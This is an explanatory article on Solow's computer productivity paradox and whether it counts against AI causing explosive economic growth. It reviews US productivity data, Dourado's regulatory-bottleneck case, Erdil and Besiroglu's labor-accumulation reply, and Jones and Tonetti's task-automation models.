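# The computer productivity paradox as an objection to explosive growth from AI

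## The paradox and the objection drawn from it

The productivity paradox, or Solow's paradox, is that computers spread visibly but left little trace in measured productivity growth. It is named after Robert Solow, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In July 1987, Solow reviewed a book about American manufacturing by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman for the *New York Times Book Review*. Cohen and Zysman believed that programmable automation had revolutionized the factory, but added that they did not need to show any break in the pattern of productivity growth. Solow thought this was a cop-out. In *We'd Better Watch Out* (1987), he pointed out that everyone felt they had lived through a technological revolution, yet productivity growth had slowed everywhere, including in Japan. He then wrote the sentence that became famous, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in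 the productivity statistics."

People now use the remark as an argument about artificial intelligence. Some economists and AI researchers think AI could cause explosive growth, meaning world output growing by 30% or more in a year, about ten times the usual rate. At 30% a year the world economy would double in under three years, rather than the roughly 23 years it takes at 3%. Skeptics answer that people also expected great things of computers, yet incomes per person in rich countries kept growing at about 2% a year.

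### What economists measure

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. An economy can grow only if people work more hours or produce more per hour, so explosive growth without a comparable rise in hours worked would have to show up as higher labor productivity.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that measured capital and labor do not account for. Suppose a warehouse buys more forklifts and its staff move more pallets per hour. Labor productivity has risen, but TFP need not have, because the extra forklifts can account for the extra pallets. If the manager instead rearranges the aisles and the same staff move more pallets per hour with the same forklifts, both have risen. Because TFP is what is left over, it also includes whatever statisticians failed to measure. Solow did not specify which kind of productivity he meant. Triplett (1998), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*,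 thought he must have meant TFP, but labor productivity had also slowed, so the puzzle exists with either measure.

Much of the later argument depends on a third term, the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily more of one input or task makes up for less of another. Formally, it is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when the relative price of those inputs changes by 1%. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. In an economy with two equally important tasks and a σ of 0.5, output is the harmonic mean of the amounts of the two tasks, x and y, which is 2/(1/x + 1/y). With one unit of each, output is 1. If x rises to 100 and y stays at 1, output rises only to 1.98, and even if x rises to a billion, output stays below 2.

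### The American record

Output per hour in nonfarm businesses, which make up about three-quarters of the US economy, grew 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average annual rate of change of productivity growth*. Growth then fell to 1.2% a year from 1973 to 1979, and was still only 1.4% through the 1980s and 1.5% from 1990 to 1995. Computers spread through American workplaces during this slump. About one worker in four used a computer in mid-1987, according to an article in The New York Review of Books, and about one in two a decade later.

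Productivity growth then picked up, to 2.5% a year in the second half of the 1990s and 3.0% from 2000 to 2005. The faster growth did not last, although many people had concluded that a new era had begun. *The U.S. productivity slowdown* (Sprague, 2021) puts growth from 2010 to 2018 at 0.8% a year and estimates that the slowdown after 2005 had cost American businesses $10.9 trillion in lost output by 2018. Since the end of 2019, growth has averaged 2.1% a year, the same as the average since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It was also 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

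Productivity growth rose for a decade and then fell back, so the common story that computers came and growth stayed flat is wrong. The annual index in *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2025), from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, implies that output per hour rose about 1.6% a year from 1987 to 1995, 3.0% from 1995 to 2005, and 1.5% from 2005 to 2019. By 2005, American workers were producing roughly 15% more per hour than they would have at the earlier pace. Economists call this a level effect, meaning a one-time rise in output rather than a lasting rise in its growth rate.

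### How much of it came from computers

Before the revival, economists had to explain why computers seemed to do so little for productivity. Brynjolfsson (1993) reviewed the evidence in *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology*, some of which was unfavorable to computers. Catherine Morrison and Ernst Berndt had estimated that an extra dollar spent on information technology in manufacturing returned about 80 cents. Stephen Roach had found that output per production worker rose 16.9% between the mid-1970s and 1986, while output per information worker fell 6.6%. Brynjolfsson distrusted Roach's comparison. If a trucking firm buys scheduling software and replaces two drivers with one clerk, it makes fewer deliveries per information worker even though it has become more productive.

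Brynjolfsson sorted the possible explanations into four groups. The first was mismeasurement. Computers bring variety, speed and better service, which the statistics capture badly, so a shirtmaker who offers more colors and sizes can look less productive than a rival who makes only one kind of shirt. The second was lags, since firms and workers may need years to learn to use a new technology. The third was redistribution, in which a firm's computers win business from its competitors but add nothing to the total. The fourth was mismanagement, the possibility that managers kept buying computers that were not worth the money. Only the last two imply that the economy had no benefit to measure or wait for. Brynjolfsson warned that "a shortfall of evidence is not necessarily evidence of a shortfall," and thought it too early to choose among the explanations.

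He also made a calculation that explains much of the paradox in its early years. The stock of information technology was worth about 10% of a year's national output, so a 20% return on it would have raised output by 2%. But the country had taken some 30 years to build up that stock, so the gain came to about 0.06% a year, far too small to notice among everything else that affects an economy.

Growth accounting is the careful version of the same calculation. It splits the growth of output as follows:

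growth of output = (s_C × growth of computer capital) + (s_K × growth of other capital) + (s_L × growth of labor) + growth of TFP

Each s is a cost share, the fraction of total income paid to that input. An input with a 1% share that grows 20% a year adds 0.2 percentage points to growth. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel in 1994, and Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh in 1995, ran this calculation for computers in the United States. Triplett reported that both pairs found a contribution of around 0.2 points a year. Computers made up at most about 2% of the capital stock. Even when Oliner and Sichel assumed that computers earned unusually high returns, the figure rose only to 0.3 or 0.4.

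The revival looks different. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contributions to labor productivity growth* breaks down postwar growth by source, using slightly different dates. All figures are percentages a year, and some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Period | From TFP | From more capital per hour | From a more skilled workforce | Total growth of labor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
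| 1948–60 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| 1960–73 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| 1973–81 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 1981–97 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 1997–2005 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 3.3 |
| 2005–18 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

Labor productivity growth was 1.6 percentage points higher in 1997–2005 than in 1981–97. Faster TFP growth accounted for 1.0 point of the increase, and capital investment for 0.6. As Sprague noted, capital's contribution had stayed between 0.7 and 1.0 points for five decades, but it nearly doubled in 1997–2005.

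The table does not separate computers from other capital, but Oliner and Sichel did in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000). Labor productivity growth rose by about one percentage point between the first and second halves of the 1990s, and they attributed about two-thirds of that increase to the use and production of information technology. Jorgenson and Stiroh, in *Raising the Speed Limit* (2000), also gave information technology a large role, because computers got cheaper, firms bought more of them, and the industries that made them rapidly became more productive.

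If these estimates are right, computers did show up in the productivity statistics, though late and only for a while. A gain of two-thirds of a percentage point is large for American productivity growth, but small next to the 27 points needed to go from 3% growth to explosive growth of 30%.

### The objection, premise by premise

With the record corrected, the objection runs like this:

1. Computing improved enormously.
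2. It reached nearly every workplace.
3. Growth rose for about a decade and fell back, and its long-run rate did not increase.
4. AI belongs to the same class of technology as computing.
5. So we should not expect AI to make growth accelerate for long, let alone to make it explosive.

Nobody seriously disputes the first premise. According to Brynjolfsson, computing power in use in the US grew more than a hundredfold between 1970 and the early 1990s. It has kept growing since. The second premise was doubtful when Solow wrote, because three in four workers did not use a computer, but it is hard to deny now.

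The third premise is true as a description, but nobody knows how fast the economy would have grown without computers. Zvi Griliches, a leading economist of technology, accepted that the slowdown after 1973 was a problem "but not a computer problem", and suspected that something had happened to science and invention more broadly. If other sources of growth were weakening, computers may have contributed a lot just to keep the rate near 2%. Triplett also discussed how a steady growth rate means a larger absolute gain every year, so an economy needs ever more new products and methods to maintain it. Even if people see more innovation around them than they used to, it shouldn't necessarily raise the growth rate. These points make it harder to say that computers failed, but they do little to support a prediction of 30% growth, which requires a technology powerful enough to overwhelm such obstacles.

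The fourth premise is the most disputed, and the objection depends on it. In its favor, economists class computing as a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. AI fits that description too, and it is software running on computers. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson have already drawn the parallel, describing the mix of exciting new technology and weak productivity figures as a "redux" of Solow's paradox, though they were hopeful about how it would end. But general-purpose technologies can affect an economy in very different ways. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whose 2023 review of the arguments about explosive growth contains the best-known reply, reject the premise, arguing that computers left human labor scarce and sufficiently capable AI would not.

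### Dourado's case

The economist Eli Dourado made probably the strongest version of the objection in a 2023 essay. He begins with the big sectors of the economy and looks at what holds each back.

In housing, the main obstacle is land-use policy. Better software for architects will not produce more apartment buildings in a city that forbids them. Dourado had once expected the internet at least to break real estate agents' hold on home sales, but it did not. Companies need regulators' approval before they can build power plants or transmission lines, and American transport projects face much the same obstacle. Better software can find savings in both sectors, but it does not remove that obstacle. In health care, he thought AI could contribute most by making new drugs cheaper to bring to market. The obstacle there is the clinical trial, whose cost per patient had risen from $10,000 to $500,000,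 a figure he took from the health news site STAT. Dysfunction in the industry accounted for most of the increase.

Computers, the internet and smartphones did not solve these problems, and so, in Dourado's view, the economy as a whole stagnated while information technology advanced quickly. AI may not solve them either. He did expect it to transform the production of text, images and video, but the media business is perhaps 2% of world output, so doubling its output would give the economy a one-time gain of about 2%.

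He recalls streaming a video clip over a dial-up modem as a teenager in 1998, getting about one frame per second, and deciding that online video would never work. He was badly wrong about the technology, but he thinks he would have been right if he had predicted only that online video would never contribute much to economic growth.

This argument is attractive because it requires few assumptions about AI. Dourado can grant that the models will be astonishingly good. He needs AI to resemble computers only in being unable to change a zoning code or shorten a drug trial, and that version of the fourth premise is much easier to defend. Housing, energy, transport and health care are weak links in terms of σ, meaning essential tasks that hold down total output however productive the other tasks become.

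His account of the past is shakier. He suggested that the burst of 1995 to 2005 arguably owed more to the opening of China's economy than to digital technology. That fits poorly with the growth accounting and with the timing, since the revival began several years before China joined the World Trade Organization at the end of 2001. Other rich economies also traded with China but did not speed up in the same way. They had computers too, however, so their experience also counts against giving computers all the credit.

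A larger difficulty with extending his argument to explosive growth is that the claim is about world output, and rules differ from country to country. Land-use rules and drug trials explain why existing sectors in a country like the United States respond slowly to better software. But a few large economies that let AI companies build factories and power plants quickly could raise the world's growth rate even if American housing stayed as it is. Whether they could raise it tenfold depends on what else is scarce once permits are granted, and above all on whether they would still need more workers.

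## Erdil and Besiroglu's reply: computers left labor scarce

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) assessed nine objections to explosive growth in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review for Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. The eighth objection is that earlier technological revolutions did not make growth accelerate. They based their reply to the computer precedent on the scarcity of labor. Even a country that approved every building permit would eventually run short of workers, unless AI could do the work.

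Erdil and Besiroglu accept most of the objection. They list electricity, cars, airplanes and computers as important technologies that did not cause explosive growth, and they agree that someone who knows only that a technology is new and important should think it unlikely to cause such growth. They apply this reasoning to fusion power, which they think would be valuable but would not make growth explosive, even if it became cheap.

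Erdil and Besiroglu mention computers only as one item in that list. They do not examine the productivity record here, and their reply does not depend on how much of the 1995–2005 revival computers caused. They argue only that AI does not belong on the list if it can do most or all of the work people do.

### Why labor is different

An accumulable input is one that an economy can build up by reinvesting its output. Bakeries that do well can order more ovens, and factories can make them. Bakeries can also hire bakers from one another, but that doesn't increase the country's total number of workers, which depends on births, migration and retirement. Spending more on bread production does little to change any of these.

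Labor is also the largest input. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu estimated that 65–70% of world output goes to paying for it. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that no other input is both so important and impossible to scale up through investment. Cheap fusion would make energy more abundant, but an economy can already produce more energy by investing. If AI could do people's jobs at low cost, a company that wanted more workers could buy more chips. Erdil and Besiroglu say that almost every standard model of growth then gives a substantial chance of explosive growth.

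A computer can replace a bookkeeper, who then finds other work, but the economy still has the same number of people to do everything that computers can't. Computers may therefore have replaced a great deal of labor without making labor accumulable. People often summarize the review's argument as "computers complemented labor, but AI will replace it," which isn't quite the same. The distinction matters because some economists object that computers did replace labor. Erdil came closer to the popular version in April 2025, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that machines substitute poorly for people, so population growth ends up limiting economic growth.

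In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) had already used this idea to explain the long history of growth. For thousands of years, more output supported more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output again. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% a year to 0.3%, and then only a few hundred to reach 3%. Around 1880, people in the richest countries started having fewer children as they became richer. Extra output no longer led to extra people, and growth stopped accelerating. AI that substituted well for people in both production and research would restart the process, with AI systems taking the place of the additional people.

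If Davidson's account is right, we should expect steady growth during the computer age, because better tools did not lead people to have more children. This greatly weakens the objection. But the century of steady growth is only weak evidence for the account, since many other theories also fit it. The evidence that growth accelerated before modern times comes from rough estimates of output, and nobody has observed a modern economy in which labor could be accumulated.

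### When growth accelerates

The main model in the review has two equations. The first is for output:

Y = A × K^β

Here Y is output, A is TFP, and K is the stock of accumulable inputs. The exponent β is the percentage by which output rises when K rises by 1%. An economy that could copy every factory along with its entire staff should be able to double its output, so β would be about 1.

The second equation is for new ideas, which raise A:

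growth rate of A = constant × I^λ / A^φ

I is spending on research. A higher λ means extra research spending has a larger effect, and a higher φ means ideas get harder to find more quickly as technology advances. The ratio λ/φ matters because it is the percentage by which A eventually rises if research spending goes up by 1% and stays there. Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of about 0.32 for this ratio from estimates for the US economy by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues.

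Growth accelerates when λ/φ + β is greater than 1. Suppose that output rises by 1% and the economy keeps investing the same share of it. The economy eventually has 1% more accumulable inputs, which raise output by β%, and 1% more research, which raises it by another 0.32%. This extra output funds a further round of investment. Each round adds more than the one before if the sum is above 1, but if it is below 1, each round adds less and the process fades out.

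The numbers in this example are made up but ordinary. Suppose the number of workers is fixed and only machines and buildings are accumulable, with an exponent of 0.3. The sum is then 0.62. A 1% improvement leads to another 0.62%, then 0.38%, then 0.24%, and the total approaches about 2.6%. A much better computer makes the initial improvement larger, but the sum stays at 0.62 unless the computer takes over so much work that capital's exponent rises. Now suppose AI makes labor accumulable and β is close to 1. The sum is then 1.32, and the same 1% improvement leads to another 1.32%, then 1.74%, then 2.30%.

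β does not have to be exactly 1, since anything above 0.68 is enough. Hear This Idea has Besiroglu explaining that estimates for the American economy are close to 1, so even weak returns to research would push the sum over the line. But those estimates describe an economy with room to expand. If land, energy or something nobody has thought of became the new scarce input, β could fall.

Erdil and Besiroglu think land and energy leave plenty of room for growth. The sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the planet's 100 million square kilometers of habitable land. They also make a cruder estimate from history. Growth rates rose roughly thirtyfold after the farming era before population became a bottleneck, and from this one case they calculate a 40% chance that some new bottleneck appears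 before growth rates rise another tenfold. After looking at particular inputs, they settle on a substantially lower figure. Trusting this search more than the historical base rate seems reasonable, but it can't rule out bottlenecks that nobody thought to check.

A sum above 1 also doesn't tell us when growth would reach 30%, or whether something would stop it at 10%. For that, Erdil and Besiroglu use a simpler model with no technological progress at all, in which the economy divides its investment between ordinary capital and AI workers. Growth exceeds 30% a year if

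cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. Assuming that an AI worker needs as much computation as a human brain, about 10^15 operations a second on their preferred estimate, they get a cost of around $15,000. The economy would then have to invest about 20% of its output, which is normal for a rich country.

The result depends heavily on that cost. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. According to the review, hardware prices halve about every 2.5 years, which would close a tenfold gap in a little over eight years. Robots would add to the cost, because $15,000 buys only the computing. An industrial robot cost around $100,000, and if every AI worker needed one at that price, the required investment rate would be about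 83%. Many jobs don't need a robot, and mass production would make robots cheaper, but the calculation is much less reassuring for construction than for accounting.

### If some work still needs people

The reply so far depends on AI doing nearly everything. Erdil and Besiroglu also consider an AI that leaves some tasks to people, and ask how large a level effect it would have.

Imagine an economy with many equally important tasks and its workers spread evenly among them. AI makes output on most of these tasks practically unlimited, but a fraction f remains unautomated. Take f = 0.1 and σ = 0.5. Removing the limits on the other 90% of tasks raises output tenfold, even if nobody changes jobs. The people who did those tasks can then move to the remaining tenth, which gets ten times as many workers, and output rises tenfold again. The general formula is

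rise in output = (1/f)^(σ/(1 − σ)) × (1/f) = (1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

The first factor comes from removing the limits and the second from moving the workers. With these numbers, the total is 100-fold. In the earlier example of two tasks with σ = 0.5, the upper limit was 2 because no workers moved from the first task to the second. If workers had moved, the limit would have been 4, which is what the formula gives for f = 0.5.

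The results vary enormously:

| Share of tasks left to people (f) | σ = 1/3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 50% | 2.8-fold | 4-fold | 10-fold |
| 25% | 8-fold | 16-fold | 102-fold |
| 10% | 32-fold | 100-fold | 2,150-fold |
| 5% | 89-fold | 400-fold | 21,700-fold |

The top row roughly represents a technology like computing. With σ = 0.5, automating the first tenth of tasks raises output by 23%, which adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth if it takes thirty years. Going from 20% of tasks unautomated to 10% would by itself quadruple output. Nobody knows what fraction of tasks computers automated, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a modest gain from computers is compatible with a huge one from AI.

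The growth rate also depends on how quickly automation happens. At a steady pace, a 100-fold rise must happen within about 17.5 years to reach 30% a year. Spread over 40 years, it comes to 12% a year. The pace would probably not be steady, however, because automating the last tasks adds the most, and Erdil and Besiroglu expect growth to be fastest near the end. Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy, who is more doubtful, have argued about how long automation would take.

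Erdil and Besiroglu rightly consider this argument less robust than their others. It assumes unlimited output on the automated tasks, but they calculated that all the computing hardware in the world at the time could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers at most, fewer than the number of people employed in the United States. They also had little evidence about f. Their range for σ, 0.45 to 0.87, comes from studies of how easily capital replaces labor across the whole US economy, which may differ from how easily one task substitutes for another. If tasks are harder to substitute than that range implies, the gains are much smaller.

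Erdil thinks the burden of proof is now on the economists who cite bottlenecks. In the 2025 interview with Patel, he asked them to name the tasks that would stay unautomated, how much of output these account for, and what value of σ they assume. He is right to ask, because "there will be bottlenecks" is compatible with both 4% and 40% growth. But anyone predicting explosive growth should answer the same questions, and Erdil and Besiroglu could not say in their review which tasks would remain either.

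### Whether the statistics would miss it

Brynjolfsson gave mismeasurement as one explanation for the paradox, and perhaps AI too could transform the economy without anyone measuring it. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that the measured effects of information technology looked so small partly because statistical agencies were slow to include new products.

They doubt that the same error could hide explosive growth, partly because early estimates of output in the large rich economies do not differ systematically from later, more complete ones. This is weak evidence, since both sets of estimates could leave out the same things, such as free online services. But the review also cites an estimate by Leonard Nakamura, Jon Samuels and Rachel Soloveichik that counting free content would have raised US growth by only about 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014, when the economy was growing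 by about 2.5% a year.

To report 30% growth as 3%, agencies would have to miss 27 points a year, which is 900 times the 0.03 points. Erdil and Besiroglu judge this "unlikely", by which they mean a probability of 10% to 33%. That seems too high, because an economy growing at 30% would need vastly more electricity, steel and factory space, which are easy to count. The 0.03 figure also makes it harder to argue that the real benefits of computers went unmeasured, at least for free content.

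### How confident they are

Erdil and Besiroglu think it "very unlikely" (a probability of 1% to 10%) that the computer precedent blocks explosive growth. They assume in this estimate that AI can substitute for human workers. If it can't, or if regulation or slow automation limits growth, computers may still be a good guide to AI's effects, but for reasons they count under other objections.

Erdil and Besiroglu rate five of the nine objections "unlikely" to block explosive growth and four "very unlikely", but the risks add up. If the nine were independent, the chance that none succeeded would be between 9% and 57%. They think the objections are not independent, because an AI that could get around one obstacle would probably be good at getting around others, and this makes the combined risk smaller. They conclude that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not", or 33% to 66%,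 if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, here meaning AI that can do most or all economic tasks. They call any estimate under 20% unreasonably low.

Elsewhere in the review, Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds to both widespread automation and explosive growth occurring. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the review, puts the odds at "perhaps slightly better than even". Both statements fit the 33–66% range only if AGI this century is fairly likely. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against high confidence because the growth models are untested under these conditions, and institutions and culture may matter more than they do in the models.

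Erdil now finds regulation the strongest objection. He told Patel in 2025 that it was not unreasonable to put the chance of effective global restrictions at 10% to 20%. He thinks people infer too much from the regulation of housing and nuclear power, because loosening those rules would be useful but would not double the economy, while widespread automation could do far more than that. Erdil and Besiroglu also point to England, which tried from the 1780s to the 1840s to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving the country, but failed because people smuggled them out. However, England was trying to keep technology from foreigners. Dourado's obstacles are rules that countries impose on themselves, such as limits on building apartments, and smuggling does little to get around those.

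Neither Erdil nor Besiroglu has given up on explosive growth, but they have expected it to take a while. By 2025 they had founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. Erdil then expected AI to be able to do everything a remote worker does by around 2045, and Besiroglu expected it about five years sooner. Erdil has since moved to Google DeepMind and shortened his forecast. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives his median date for full automation as 2040. If that includes physical work, his forecast has moved by more than five years, because the 2045 date covered only remote work. Erdil also sees a 10% to 20% chance that, within three years, AI systems will improve themselves fast enough to make about ten years of progress in six months without any additional computer chips.

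## The first counter-reply: computers did replace labor, and growth did not speed up

Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI to end the shortage of workers that limited earlier technologies. Some growth economists doubt that this makes AI so different, because machines have been replacing workers since the Industrial Revolution, yet growth in the richest countries has stayed steady.

### Two centuries of automation

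Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of a process that has gone on for at least 200 years, from the spinning jenny through steam and electricity to computer chips. They wanted to know why so much automation had not made growth accelerate. In a model that Joseph Zeira published in 1998, it should have:

growth of output per worker = g / (1 − α)

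Here g is the growth rate of TFP and α is the share of tasks that machines do. If TFP grows 1% a year and machines do a third of the tasks, output per worker grows 1.5% a year. If machines do two-thirds, it grows 3%, and capital's share of income doubles as well. But growth and capital's share were both roughly constant for most of the twentieth century.

Aghion and his coauthors explained this with William Baumol's 1967 observation that sectors where productivity rises quickly tend to shrink as a share of the economy. When farms became far more productive, food got cheap and people spent most of their money on other things, so further progress in farming did little for total output. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve." Automation keeps moving tasks into the fast-improving part of the economy, while falling prices keep shrinking that part's share of income.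 If the two forces balance, growth stays steady even when machines do nearly everything. The same limits can prevent explosive growth when AI automates research.

If this is right, we should expect steady growth when computers replace labor but leave some essential tasks to people, so steady growth doesn't show that computers failed to replace labor.

### Replacing labor in some tasks and complementing it in others

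Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turned this idea into estimates for the American economy, which they call preliminary. In their model, either machines or people can do a task:

output of a task = (machine productivity × machines) + (human productivity × people)

Machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task, so a company uses whichever is cheaper. Across tasks, σ is only 0.3. Once software can calculate a payroll more cheaply than a clerk, the company stops paying clerks to do it. But it still needs someone to negotiate with the union, and the software complements that person's labor instead of replacing it.

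Computers did replace labor, so the popular contrast, in which computers complemented labor and AI will replace it, is wrong about computers. Erdil and Besiroglu's narrower claim, that computers left labor scarce, still holds. Jones and Tonetti's model depends on it, because tasks that only people can do hold back growth in the model, and people improve slowly.

Charles Jones, who worked on both papers, writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers in his own profession invert matrices at enormous speed, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. In slides for a talk in May 2026, he also discussed radiologists. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that we should stop training them, but there are now more of them and they earn more. Jones explains that radiologists do more than read scans. Automating three-quarters of a job can raise wages, while automating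 all of it, as self-driving cars might do with Uber drivers' work, lowers them.

The best evidence that computing has this kind of limited effect is the share of income that goes to computers. Jones and Tonetti report that in American private business this share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computers do vastly more than they did in 2000. With σ below 1, the share falls when computers get better and cheaper faster than people find new uses for them.

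The share could also have fallen much further. With σ = 0.5, if computers did only a fixed set of tasks, their share would have halved every time computing doubled relative to output, and decades of doublings would have reduced it to practically nothing. It has stayed at a few percent, which suggests that computers kept taking over new work. The figures come from data published in December 2024, so they miss most of the recent spending on AI data centers.

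### Freezing automation in 1950

How much of past growth came from giving machines new tasks? To estimate this, Jones and Tonetti split TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's cost share × machine advantage

The machine advantage is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people improve at theirs. Baseline growth covers people's improvement and everything else, such as better products. From 1950 to 2023, TFP in private business grew 1.2% a year and capital's cost share averaged 0.35. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the machine advantage was at least 3.6 percentage points a year, which leaves baseline growth of about −0.1% a year.

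They then imagine that machines kept improving after 1950 but never took over another task, so an adding machine could become a billion times faster, but no computer could ever sort the mail. Machines' work would get so cheap that capital's cost share would fall to almost zero by 2023, instead of reaching 42%, and the machine advantage would stop mattering. At least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared.

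That number is much less reliable than it looks. To calculate it, Jones and Tonetti needed the share of tasks that machines had taken over in each decade, which nobody had collected. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list important tasks in each sector and judge how far each had been automated. Its answers imply that machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over an average of 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called this use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results.

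If the true automation rate is half of ChatGPT's estimate, the machine advantage in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. Baseline growth rises to as much as 1.1%, nearly all of actual TFP growth. Jones and Tonetti leave the corresponding entry for lost growth blank. The 87% also depends on σ. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, meaning that TFP would have fallen without new automation. The 87% is therefore a result of the model's assumptions, not a measured fact about the American economy. But improving the same old machines runs into diminishing returns for any σ below 1.

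### What unlimited computing would be worth

Jones and Tonetti also ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now have a cost share of s. Output would be multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. With σ = 0.5, infinite amounts of it would raise output by about 2%, and with σ = 0.3 by less than 1%. This resembles Dourado's estimate for the media business. For all the cognitive work that a person could do remotely with a computer, they assume a cost share of one-third, or half of what the economy pays to labor. With σ = 0.3, output rises by only 19%. (Jones and Tonetti round this down to 18%, but Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives 19% from the published version of Jones's essay.)

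Nineteen percent seems absurdly low for infinite amounts of accounting, programming and legal advice. One reason is that the formula leaves everyone where they are. The accountants whom AI replaces don't become nurses or electricians. The formula in Erdil and Besiroglu's review, (1/f)^(1/(1 − σ)), moves them to the tasks that remain. If the unautomated fraction f equals 1 − s, the only difference is an extra factor of 1/(1 − s), but it can matter enormously:

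| What becomes unlimited | σ | Output multiplied by, if nobody moves | Output multiplied by, if freed inputs move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, at a 4% cost share | 0.5 | 1.04 | 1.085 |
| Work with a 10% cost share | 0.5 | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Cognitive work, at a one-third cost share | 0.3 | 1.19 | 1.78 |
| 95% of all tasks | 0.3 | 3.6 | 72 |

For computing, both formulas give something like Solow's paradox. Even the larger gain of 8.5%, spread over thirty years, adds less than 0.3 percentage points to annual growth. We therefore can't use the weak effect of computers to decide which side is right about AI.

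The 4% probably understates what computers have done, because it measures what businesses pay for computers now, after the price collapsed. Before that, companies paid typists, filing clerks and switchboard operators to do some of the same work, and their wages may have added up to much more. The right share for judging the past is what the work cost before computers took it over. Nobody has a good estimate of that, but even if it was 10%, the gain would be 11% or 23%, which is still easy to overlook when spread over decades.

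When 95% of tasks are automated, the choice of formula changes the gain twentyfold, from 3.6-fold to 72-fold. To produce growth of 30% a year, the smaller gain would have to arrive within about five years, while the larger could take sixteen. In the long run the larger figure is closer to the truth, because people change jobs. Farm workers and their children moved into factories and offices. Jones and Tonetti's own theory also implies the larger gain. In their full model, automation concentrates labor on the remaining tasks, and in the simplest case the gain has the same exponent, 1/(1 − σ), as in the review. But they leave out this movement of labor when they calculate the gain from making a fixed set of tasks infinitely productive, whether that is software, cognitive work or 95% of all tasks. That is reasonable for the first few years after a sudden burst of automation, before laid-off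 accountants can retrain as electricians, but not for the long run.

### Growth explodes in this model too

For the longer run, Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research.

If automation continues at its historical pace, growth in American income per person rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than with constant growth. If machines throughout the economy instead improve as quickly as in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2% in 2020, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones's May slides have a faster version of this scenario, "Moore's Law everywhere", in which growth reaches 13% by 2040.

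Nobody should take infinite income literally, but growth has to pass 30% before income could get there, so a paper subtitled "How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion" contains a scenario in which American growth becomes explosive within about 35 years. The scenario's dates are already too early, because American productivity growth since 2019 has been only about half the rate at which the simulation begins. The scenario also covers only the United States.

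Long-run growth depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. If machines can eventually do them all, growth explodes even at the historical pace of automation, although the two paths look the same for the first 75 years.

In their middle case, the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. The outcome then depends on a number they call Φ, which has the same role as the sum λ/φ + β in the review. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and settles at a constant rate if it is below 1. A rough formula for it is

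Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%

where x is the automation rate, 0.5% is the rate at which people improve, and 3% is the growth rate of total output. The full calculation gives 0.95 at the historical pace and 2.06 at the computer industry's pace. A Φ of 0.95 leads eventually to growth of 19% a year, but the economy takes an extremely long time to get close to it.

Small changes matter a lot when Φ is this close to 1. With σ = 0.5 instead of 0.3, the rough formula gives Φ = 1.3 at the historical pace, so growth would explode even without unusually fast automation. With half of ChatGPT's automation rate, Φ is about 0.57 and growth settles at roughly 1.3% a year. A proper recalibration would change other parameters too, so these figures are only indicative. But if changing one uncertain input can move the model from stagnation to explosion, the model is weak evidence for either.

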